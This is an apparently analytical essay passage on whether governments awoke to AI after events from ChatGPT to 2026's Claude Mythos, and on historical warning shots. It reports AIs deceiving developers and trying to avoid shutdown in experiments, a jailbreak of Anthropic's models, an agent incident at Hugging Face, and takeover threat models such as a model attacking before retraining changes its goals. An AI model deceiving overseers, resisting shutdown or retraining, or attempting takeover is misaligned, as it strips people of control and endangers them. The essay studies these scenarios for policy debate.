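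| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | As a type: an AI skilled at hacking | American officials, the European Commission | Executive order, export controls, White House Accord | The controls lasted 19 days; the order and Accord still stood in December |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No | Mathematicians and commentators | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

### A forum post in April 2022

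In the first week of April 2022, Google announced PaLM, a language model much larger than GPT-3, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into pictures. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum long concerned with the dangers of AI, concluded from that week's research that there was a more than 30% chance that crunch time had already begun, in which case AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The contributor urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that pays for much of the research on AI risk, to "pull the fire alarm" by moving together into advocacy. They would first try to persuade AI researchers, with the aim of limiting the use of computing power.

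Several readers objected to the plan even if the forecast was right. One thought the movement would use up its credibility and achieve nothing, because the post described no action with a real chance of working. Another feared more that the alarm would succeed, and that governments would rush into badly aimed bans to look as if they were doing everything possible. The evidence was also weaker than it looked, because laboratories tend to announce results in clusters before major conferences. Within days the author decided the call was unlikely to produce a coordinated effort and withdrew it, but kept the probability estimate.

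In the discussion, a machine learning researcher described shortening their timeline in steps. About 15 years earlier, they had expected to wait 60 to 90 years. AlphaGo's success at Go cut this to 40 to 60 years, the language model GPT-2 cut it to 15 to 30, and by April 2022 the estimate was 2 to 15. The midpoint fell from 75 years to 8.5, and no single event accounted for most of the change.

The forecast may still prove right. Three to seven years from April 2022 is April 2025 to April 2029, a period that includes Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder. But there is no sign that any government or company acted on the post, so it did not cause a wake-up.

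### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it brought AI to the public's attention. This would have been hard to predict from AI's capabilities, because the model behind ChatGPT was not much of an advance. It belonged to a series that had finished training early that year, and developers could already pay to use similar models. ChatGPT was new because anyone could talk to it for free.

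Companies reacted to ChatGPT's value first. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. In May Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue about 50% above analysts' expectations, and its shares rose 24% in a day. But the largest technology companies' capital spending fell slightly in 2023 and only began to rise steeply in 2024, so by that measure they woke up more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

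The alarm about AI's dangers started with GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

A second, much shorter statement had a clearer effect. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety warned that AI could cause human extinction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fisher and Severini report in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed measures for governing AI and described them as a direct response to the warning. They add that Guterres presented the warning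 as the shared view of experts, although experts disagreed deeply about whether AI would transform society at all.

In the United States, 15 companies made voluntary safety commitments during 2023. On 30 October, President Joe Biden issued an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. The order came five months after the extinction statement, seven and a half months after GPT-4 and eleven months after ChatGPT, so whether it passes the six-month test depends on which of these was the trigger.

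The change proved less firm than it first seemed. By July 2024 federal agencies had finished every task the order set for its first 270 days, and Apple had joined the voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. International meetings shifted in the same direction. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, contrasts the 2023 declaration from Bletchley Park in Britain, which had 28 signatories and focused on safety, with the 2026 declaration from New Delhi, which emphasised voluntary measures led by industry.

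Some effects lasted. Britain set up a testing institute in November 2023, and it was still examining new models three years later under a different name. European lawmakers had been working on the AI Act since 2021. After ChatGPT appeared, they added duties for developers of general-purpose models, and those duties took effect in August 2025. A six-month test misses the European duties, although they outlasted the American executive order.

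### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that reasons step by step before answering. It did about as well as OpenAI's best available reasoning model on several tests. A week later Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, in one day. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". One of Muehlhauser's readers had used nearly the same phrase in 2013.

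The market's first reaction was the opposite of a wake-up in Davidson's sense. Investors sold Nvidia because they feared that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought. They were reacting to a figure that had already been public for a month, a cost of under $6 million for the final training run of R1's base model. The main change in late January was that more people were paying attention. DeepSeek's app had by then climbed to the top of the American download charts.

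Governments responded quickly, mostly to the fact that DeepSeek was Chinese. Australia banned its products from government devices in early February because of security concerns, and other governments imposed similar bans. In April the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, but in July agreed to let them resume. That month Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

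The American government also published its AI strategy in July, under an official title that begins "Winning the Race" (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the fall in share prices, with a deadline of 180 days. It would therefore have appeared at about that time even if investors had ignored R1, although the episode may have influenced its contents.

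### Claude Mythos Preview and the American government

Of the five events, Mythos came closest to something forecasters had described in advance. In both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, an AI skilled at hacking alarms officials in Washington. In April 2026 Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and at first gave access only to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model that could take over a small, weakly defended simulated network.

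The best evidence of how officials reacted is The Wall Street Journal's reporting, summarised in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). Unnamed officials told the newspaper that Mythos had set off fears of damaging cyberattacks and that they had held urgent calls around the clock for days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about attacks on banks. The Journal's article, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), describes senior officials meeting almost daily in the following months to work out possible safeguards.

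Their first attempt at a policy, an executive order, nearly failed. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump did so after calls from David Sacks, an investor who had been his chief adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. According to Newsday (2026), Trump postponed the order because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. The postponement angered Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and they then persuaded Trump to sign a weaker version on 2 June.

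*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with the May draft. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer could release it to other trusted partners. The signed order allowed 30 days; some in the industry had pushed for 14.

### What the June order was about

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, refers to the kind of ability that made Mythos alarming, though it doesn't mention Mythos by name. It directs officials to develop a classified test of the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", and the head of the National Security Agency then decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may choose to give the government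 early access. Other sections give agencies 30 days to start strengthening their computer defences and to set up a centre with industry for finding and repairing software flaws.

The order's wording and the officials' accounts are good evidence that AI's skill at hacking prompted the order, and fairly good evidence that Mythos was the model that drew officials' attention to it. The danger they recognised was narrow, as the order does not cover AGI, biological weapons or AI that escapes human control. It also rules out any compulsory licence for new models, and its stated aims include "global AI dominance".

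In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing models at all. But PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that the order closely resembled the Biden requirement Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, except that it was voluntary. The administration had dismissed one warning about AI, but after another it returned to a similar policy. This looks like an example of Kokotajlo's suggestion that actors might need to wake up more than once.

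### The export controls and the Accord

Ten days after signing the order, the administration went beyond voluntary measures and imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that the company had just released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic responded by shutting off access to both models.

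Masnick and Gellis write in *Mythos stories* that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, alerted the government. If so, officials were reacting to a failure of the safeguards around a capable model, not to its capability alone. The capability still mattered, because a jailbreak of a weak model would hardly concern the NSA.

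One response to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests instead that officials were punishing Anthropic and were not seriously frightened. They had been in dispute with the company for almost a year over limits on military uses of its AI. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the next intervention: on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government, which counts against punishment as the full explanation. The dispute could still have made officials harsher towards Anthropic, which lost access to models it had already released.

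These decisions convinced many observers that the scheme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a licensing regime in practice, and Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. The export controls were brief, and Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

Officials had other reasons for concern by the time of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In July, hundreds of coordinated AI agents from OpenAI were involved in an incident affecting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Journal's sources said this deepened fears about AI operating outside human control. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the Accord as Washington's response to a series of such safety failures.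 The Accord came less than six months after Mythos, but the timing alone does not show that Mythos led to it.

In the one-page Accord, six companies agreed to outside evaluation and independent oversight by their boards, among other controls. The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it and described it as only "a start".

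It is unclear whether these measures will last. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy for eight months, then left her post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the resulting gap.

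The work continued after her departure. On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the Accord's aims, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The Accord provides no legal penalty for missing the deadlines.

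### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

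The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known example of someone who changed their mind that month because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel was reacting to a series of earlier results, not to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came a week after the essay.

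On 30 November, ten days after the proof, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is not evidence that the proof woke anyone up.

It is too early to judge the proof's lasting effects. Two weeks after it, no government had had time to pass a law or change a budget in response, and the six-month period runs until May 2027. The official response may be weaker than it was to Mythos. An AI that can break into banks is an immediate problem for a treasury secretary, but no minister is responsible for responding to a proof about prime numbers, even if it is better evidence of how capable AI has become.

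### Thresholds that settled nothing

People have tried to avoid such confusion by choosing a test in advance. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored of chess. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Hofstadter decided that chess did not require thought, and stopped treating success at it as a sign of general intelligence. In 2014, however, he told researchers at Google that AI's wider progress terrified him, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019).

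Something similar happened with the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who had five minutes chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. By then many researchers had concluded that imitating human conversation was a poor measure of intelligence, and the result led to no change of policy.

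The Go program AlphaGo had more effect on the Chinese government than on most AI sceptics. It beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in China in May 2017, and less than two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. However, officials had begun preparing the plan before that match. AlphaGo also belonged to a company owned by Google, so the government may have been reacting to foreign competition as much as to progress in AI.

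In written forecasts, Paul Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard. Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability, so by the usual rule for comparing forecasts, it should double the odds in favour of his general view of AI progress. Someone who first thought the two views equally likely should therefore move to 67% for Yudkowsky's, which is a real update but far from enough to settle the argument.

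Fisher and Severini explain why results such as a chess victory or a medal in mathematics do little to settle the debate between "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and sceptics. The two sides disagree about questions that such results don't answer, including whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress keeps accelerating.

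The futurist Ray Kurzweil's theory shows how flexible such beliefs can be. He holds that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but that a succession of technologies keeps overall progress exponential. Continued rapid progress would fit this theory, and so would a slowdown in language models, since another technology could take over. Sceptics can also explain away each success, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

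### Why hindsight picks the winners

Even a forecaster who knows which capability is coming can misjudge what people will react to. ChatGPT and R1 both caused a stir months or weeks after similar technology, or the key facts about it, became available. In each case a popular app set off the reaction. Reactions also depend on who stands to gain or lose. R1 came from a Chinese company and threatened the value of American shares. An equally good model from an American laboratory would probably have caused less excitement. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to develop it first, so a government may respond to a technical result by focusing on its rivals instead of the risks.

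The list of five events is also a product of hindsight. It omits many impressive results that nobody remembers as turning points, including the gold medals of 2025. Suppose that one notable AI result in fifty leads a government to act, and that a skilled forecaster spots 80% of these but also raises the alarm over 10% of the others. Only 14% of the alarms will then be right:

(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14.

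The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real triggers are rare. People later remember the forecaster who raised the alarm just before the government acted and forget the other forecasters.

The choice of event affects estimates of how much time is left. If governments woke up with GPT-4 in March 2023, a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act could have been in force by the summer of 2026. If they woke up with Mythos in April 2026, the same law would not be in force until the summer of 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder.

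### False alarms and crying wolf

Raising alarms may do harm if most of them are false. In 2023 a researcher who shared the concern about extinction worried that the year's campaign had been "too successful too soon". The researcher argued that if dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, by 2028 people would have seen AI's ordinary benefits and harms but no catastrophe, and the experts and politicians who had spoken up would look silly. Governments would then be hardest to persuade just as the real danger approached. The researcher advised campaigners to admit that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive, and to work with people concerned about AI's existing harms, who might look more credible in five years.

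The main reply was that even if AI could not transform the world for another 20 or 30 years, it would be doing impressive things by 2033, so few people would conclude that the warnings had been foolish. The researcher accepted this as a strong counterargument. The LessWrong poster had made a similar point in 2022, predicting that nobody would lose credibility if there was no catastrophe within three years, because the changes would be obvious by then.

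Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought this too optimistic, because people who benefit from AI and see no disaster may decide that it is harmless and that those who warned about it held back something wonderful. In an older example of this problem, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics could point to that episode when Anthropic restricted Mythos, and Masnick and Gellis acknowledged that Anthropic's caution might have been marketing.

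So far, events have supported the reply more than the worry. AI progressed quickly after 2023, and Mythos frightened American officials even though they worked for a president who had revoked Biden's order, so the earlier warnings had not made them impossible to alarm. Trump still called warnings of extinction a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). There is no way to tell whether the 2023 campaign contributed to that view, and he also had political reasons to reject a policy associated with his predecessor.

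### Was 2026 the year?

Investors and technology companies seem to have woken up to AI's value before 2026, since their capital spending had been rising steeply since 2024. Some companies more plausibly woke up to the danger in 2026. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI postponed its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day the companies signed the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

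By then, investors had also read about the danger, but it did not deter them. In the leaked prospectus for its own share sale, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. An investor may believe both and still buy the shares, like the gambler in Miller's racehorse example.

The American government is the strongest candidate for having woken up. Within months of seeing Mythos, it had written an executive order and restricted models from two companies, and the chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and the Vice President were regularly discussing AI's risks. Some of these discussions covered biological weapons as well as hacking. The military also came to value AI more. In May the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's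 *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

But the government was divided. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June, technology officials at federal agencies still lacked clear instructions from the White House on how to get and use Mythos. In October, the new task force on AI had to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Trump had the final say, and he remained committed to building AI faster than China. He also rejected calls to work with China on safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026). It is more accurate to say that a group of senior officials woke up to AI-enabled hacking in April 2026 than that the government woke up to the dangers of advanced AI.

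Other governments did less, or there is less evidence that they acted. The European Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic in June for access to Mythos. This suggests that the Commission took the model seriously, but access is only a first step towards a policy. China's leaders showed some signs of waking up to AI's value but had not merged the country's AI projects.

The case for a wake-up in 2026 is weakest for the public. Many people were worried about AI well before then, and the measure the AI Futures Project chose to track AI's prominence had not changed by August. The worst reported safety failures became widely known only after that, and the Riemann proof also came later, so a later survey could still show a change.

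## Disasters outside AI and the dispute over warning shots

Mythos alarmed American officials without causing a disaster, but many people who work on AI governance expect governments to make real sacrifices only after one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl may be the best case, if it leads to regulation before something worse happens. Others think an AI disaster would mostly cause confusion, or even speed up the AI race, and both sides cite history to support their views.

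### When warning shots have led to treaties

A comparative study written with AI in mind examines when warning shots have led to international agreements. Its main cases are the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer, and COVID-19. The author chose well-documented events that often come up in discussions of AI and that differed in how much cooperation followed. "Warning shot" here includes alarming discoveries as well as disasters.

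Success in this study means an agreement between states. Agreements were more likely when an organisation able to draft a treaty already existed, the cause of the harm was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests aligned, and a workable solution was available.

Chernobyl fits this pattern best. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Within five months, states had agreed on two binding conventions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could bring states together quickly because the Soviet Union was already a member and the agency employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

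But an agreement may do little to reduce the danger. The Chernobyl conventions require states to warn each other of nuclear accidents and set out how they can help each other afterwards, but they did not make reactors safer. The study also has more conditions than main cases, so it can't show which conditions mattered most. It describes its result as a rough map, not a predictive model.

### The ozone hole

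In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States restricted CFC spray cans within four years, while the idea was still a theory. In March 1985, countries meeting in Vienna agreed to share research and let the UN's environment programme start negotiations on controls, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* recounts. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987, 13 years after the theory and 28 months after the report.

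Historians and participants disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, its discovery spurred governments on. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause. He described the treaty as preventive action, not a response to a harmful event. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, judges that the discovery had a negligible effect on the talks. On this account, American companies had already adapted to strict rules at home, and a treaty would impose similar limits on their European competitors.

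Benedick knew what the negotiators were arguing about, but he also had an incentive to present his treaty as a triumph of foresight. The timing doesn't settle whether the ozone hole influenced the treaty, because American industry accepted international controls in September 1986, after the hole was discovered. The hole did not start the treaty process, but it may well have sped it up by alarming the public.

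The British scientists also almost didn't report their readings, which seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had provided no warning because their computers automatically discarded measurements so far below what the models predicted. In 1985 the British government, which opposed controls on CFCs, stopped paying for the Antarctic mission. An American chemical industry association paid instead, hoping to settle the question either way.

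The ozone over Antarctica collapsed without any smaller visible loss as a warning. Chlorine there had risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect. Before the collapse, anyone waiting for damage in proportion to the chlorine would have concluded that there was no problem.

The comparative study lists ready-made substitutes among the reasons for success, which is partly right. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But Benedick says the treaty's targets were initially beyond the best available technology, and that companies raced to develop substitutes once they knew the CFC market would shrink.

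The first version of the treaty did little to protect the ozone layer. In Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn't The Political Football* (2017), David Fahey, who co-chairs the treaty's scientific panel, compared that version to a brake pedal that would only make the car crash a little more slowly. Conclusive evidence against CFCs arrived six months after the signing. Governments then tightened the limits and extended them from eight chemicals to more than 90. The later versions have worked. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to projections in an account by ADST, an archive of American diplomatic history, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state between 2050 and 2070, at least 76 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

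### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a cooling fault that its operators made worse. The accident released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

An engineer had predicted something close to this accident. The official inquiry, led by John Kemeny, found that operators at another plant had earlier shut off the emergency cooling by mistake, without serious harm. The engineer worked for the company that supplied both reactors, and warned 13 months before Three Mile Island that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident. The engineer urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but it did not.

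The domestic response was quick. The Kemeny inquiry reported within seven months, and within nine months the nuclear industry had set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. The government's nuclear regulator changed its rules on training and emergency planning. These reforms directly addressed the failures that had caused the accident. The public reaction went further, and regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012.

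Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own rules but didn't negotiate a treaty, because the harm had stayed within one country. As a result, when the Chernobyl accident happened seven years later, the Soviet Union had no treaty obligation to warn its neighbours. After Chernobyl, the American institute became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators, which shows that an accident can lead to something that a later treaty or organisation builds on, even if it doesn't lead to a treaty itself.

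### COVID-19

Governments had several warnings before COVID-19. In 2003 SARS spread between continents, and health authorities contained it in about four months. Two years later, states strengthened the rules on reporting outbreaks. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, experts again called for better international preparation, but no new binding agreement followed.

COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Governments responded to the emergency within weeks, as Aschenbrenner emphasises, but they took much longer to prepare for the next pandemic. In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization agreed to negotiate a treaty, which they adopted in 2025. Nobody has direct power to enforce it, the United States does not take part, and members had yet to agree on how to share samples of dangerous pathogens.

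Yudkowsky and Soares draw a harsher lesson from COVID-19 in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some laboratories do "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious. Experts had not ruled out a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19, and few scientists do the riskiest research, so a ban would have disrupted few people's work. Yet such research was still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025. The argument for a ban doesn't depend on how COVID-19 began, since a laboratory could cause the next pandemic even if one did not cause this one. But the dispute over the origin made the subject more political and a ban harder to agree on.

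| Event | Earlier warning | Response and delay | Effect on the underlying danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | An engineer's memo 13 months before | American safety institute, 9 months | Better training and inspection in the United States |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | A theory from 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 28 months | Small at first, large after later revisions |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Three Mile Island | Two conventions, 5 months | Faster warnings and help, but no safer reactors |
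| COVID-19, 2019–20 | SARS and Ebola | Pandemic treaty, over 5 years | Some shared preparation, with no enforcement |

### The warnings that nobody remembers

People chose these disasters in hindsight, as they did the AI events proposed as a wake-up. The engineer's memo about emergency cooling is well known only because a reactor later melted down. Similar memos that managers ignored without consequences are forgotten.

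Some dangers also never produce a single shocking event. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how calls for more evidence helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. Scientists had warned of both dangers, but the harm came gradually, and the industries could keep asking for more studies.

The comparative study also leaves out policies adopted without a disaster, such as the treaties on Antarctica and outer space. The famous cases are better evidence of how a warning shot can lead to policy than of how likely it is to do so. To estimate that likelihood, a researcher would need to count all the alarming events in some field, including those that led to no policy, and compare periods with and without such events.

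### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of why some shocks change policy and others don't. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) summarises the theory as three streams that have to meet. In the problem stream, people come to think something needs government attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections and pressure from organised interests. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs can push their proposal through.

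A disaster mainly affects the first stream, by making a problem hard to ignore. People still have to write a law and persuade industry to stop opposing it. Specialists had already done much of that work before the ozone hole appeared.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events. These are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. Such an event gives existing campaign groups a chance to win support. If no organised group is ready to use it, attention may fade before anyone agrees on a response.

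A focusing event can make people take a technology seriously without making them more cautious about it, as the launch of the Sputnik satellite did in 1957. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how Americans had been vaguely aware of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons and of a long-range missile test that August, but neither had made a deep impression. Sputnik changed that and set off a space race.

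A shock can also help people enact a policy that has little to do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply after an event than before it. If a disaster leads to a law, a historian can usually find someone who had been promoting a similar law, and if it doesn't, the historian can say that the political conditions weren't right. The theory also describes democracies better than other systems. *AI Governance in the GCC States* notes that instructions from the top shape all three streams in the Gulf states. China may be similar, and only a few leaders there might have to take a warning seriously.

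### Why a shock might force action on AI

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2024) argues that faulty AI makes warning shots likely. The title refers to a video game player who charged into battle before his team was ready. If many advanced AIs exist and some are hostile to people, the first to attack may be a reckless or badly flawed one rather than the most capable. It may attack too early and fail, which could frighten governments into working together.

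Having more AI systems can raise the probability that at least one makes such an attempt. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance, that probability would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Systems with the same training or flaws would not behave independently, so the real figure could be much lower.

Two features of AI development give this view some further support. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects retraining to change its goals may have a reason to act while it is still weak. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system that is excellent at programming may badly misjudge whether people can stop it.

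The political argument is simpler: a disaster makes restrictions easier to justify. A government that restricts AI beforehand has to impose definite costs because of a forecast, while one that acts afterward can say it is responding to something that happened. Dario Amodei has said that much stronger regulation may eventually be justified, depending on clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger. If other powerful people agree, an incident could win support for regulation where arguments have failed.

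### Why society might ignore or misread it

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fail is different from the AI they fear most. They expect a superintelligence to act only when it can win. People could therefore explain a disaster caused by a weaker system in other ways. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the solution was a smarter AI that would recognise the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that danger grows in visible steps, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The sudden collapse of Antarctic ozone is a real example of damage that did not grow in proportion to its cause.

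People can also get used to warnings. AIs have already deceived their developers and tried to avoid shutdown in experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the public's response as a collective shrug. These attempts were easy to dismiss because they were rare or took place in artificial tests, and a slightly more serious attempt later will no longer be news.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people recognise a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. Elmore's example is an AI that controls medical equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. At first, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while some families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have accepted another explanation or lost interest.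 Elmore had long thought about what it would imply if a computer could hold a conversation, and so recognised ChatGPT as a warning and changed careers within months of its release.

In a passage that a reader quotes under Elmore's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen goes further and says that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see an event as a warning while another sees it as a bug that is easy to fix.

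One objection to Elmore is that few people hold the crude form of the view. A campaigner can expect a disaster to open a policy window and still prepare for it, for example by keeping draft laws ready. Elmore replied that people in AI safety had rarely presented the idea that way.

Another objection is that accidents teach engineers even when they do not change politics. Air crash investigators have made flying very safe by studying each failure in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this for aircraft and spacecraft. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the likely cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can yet trace an AI's behaviour to its cause this way, so developers retrain the AI until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

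The most systematic pessimistic analysis, from 2026, sets out eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough, emotionally affecting, sudden, surprising and obviously connected to AI. It must also turn people against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready.

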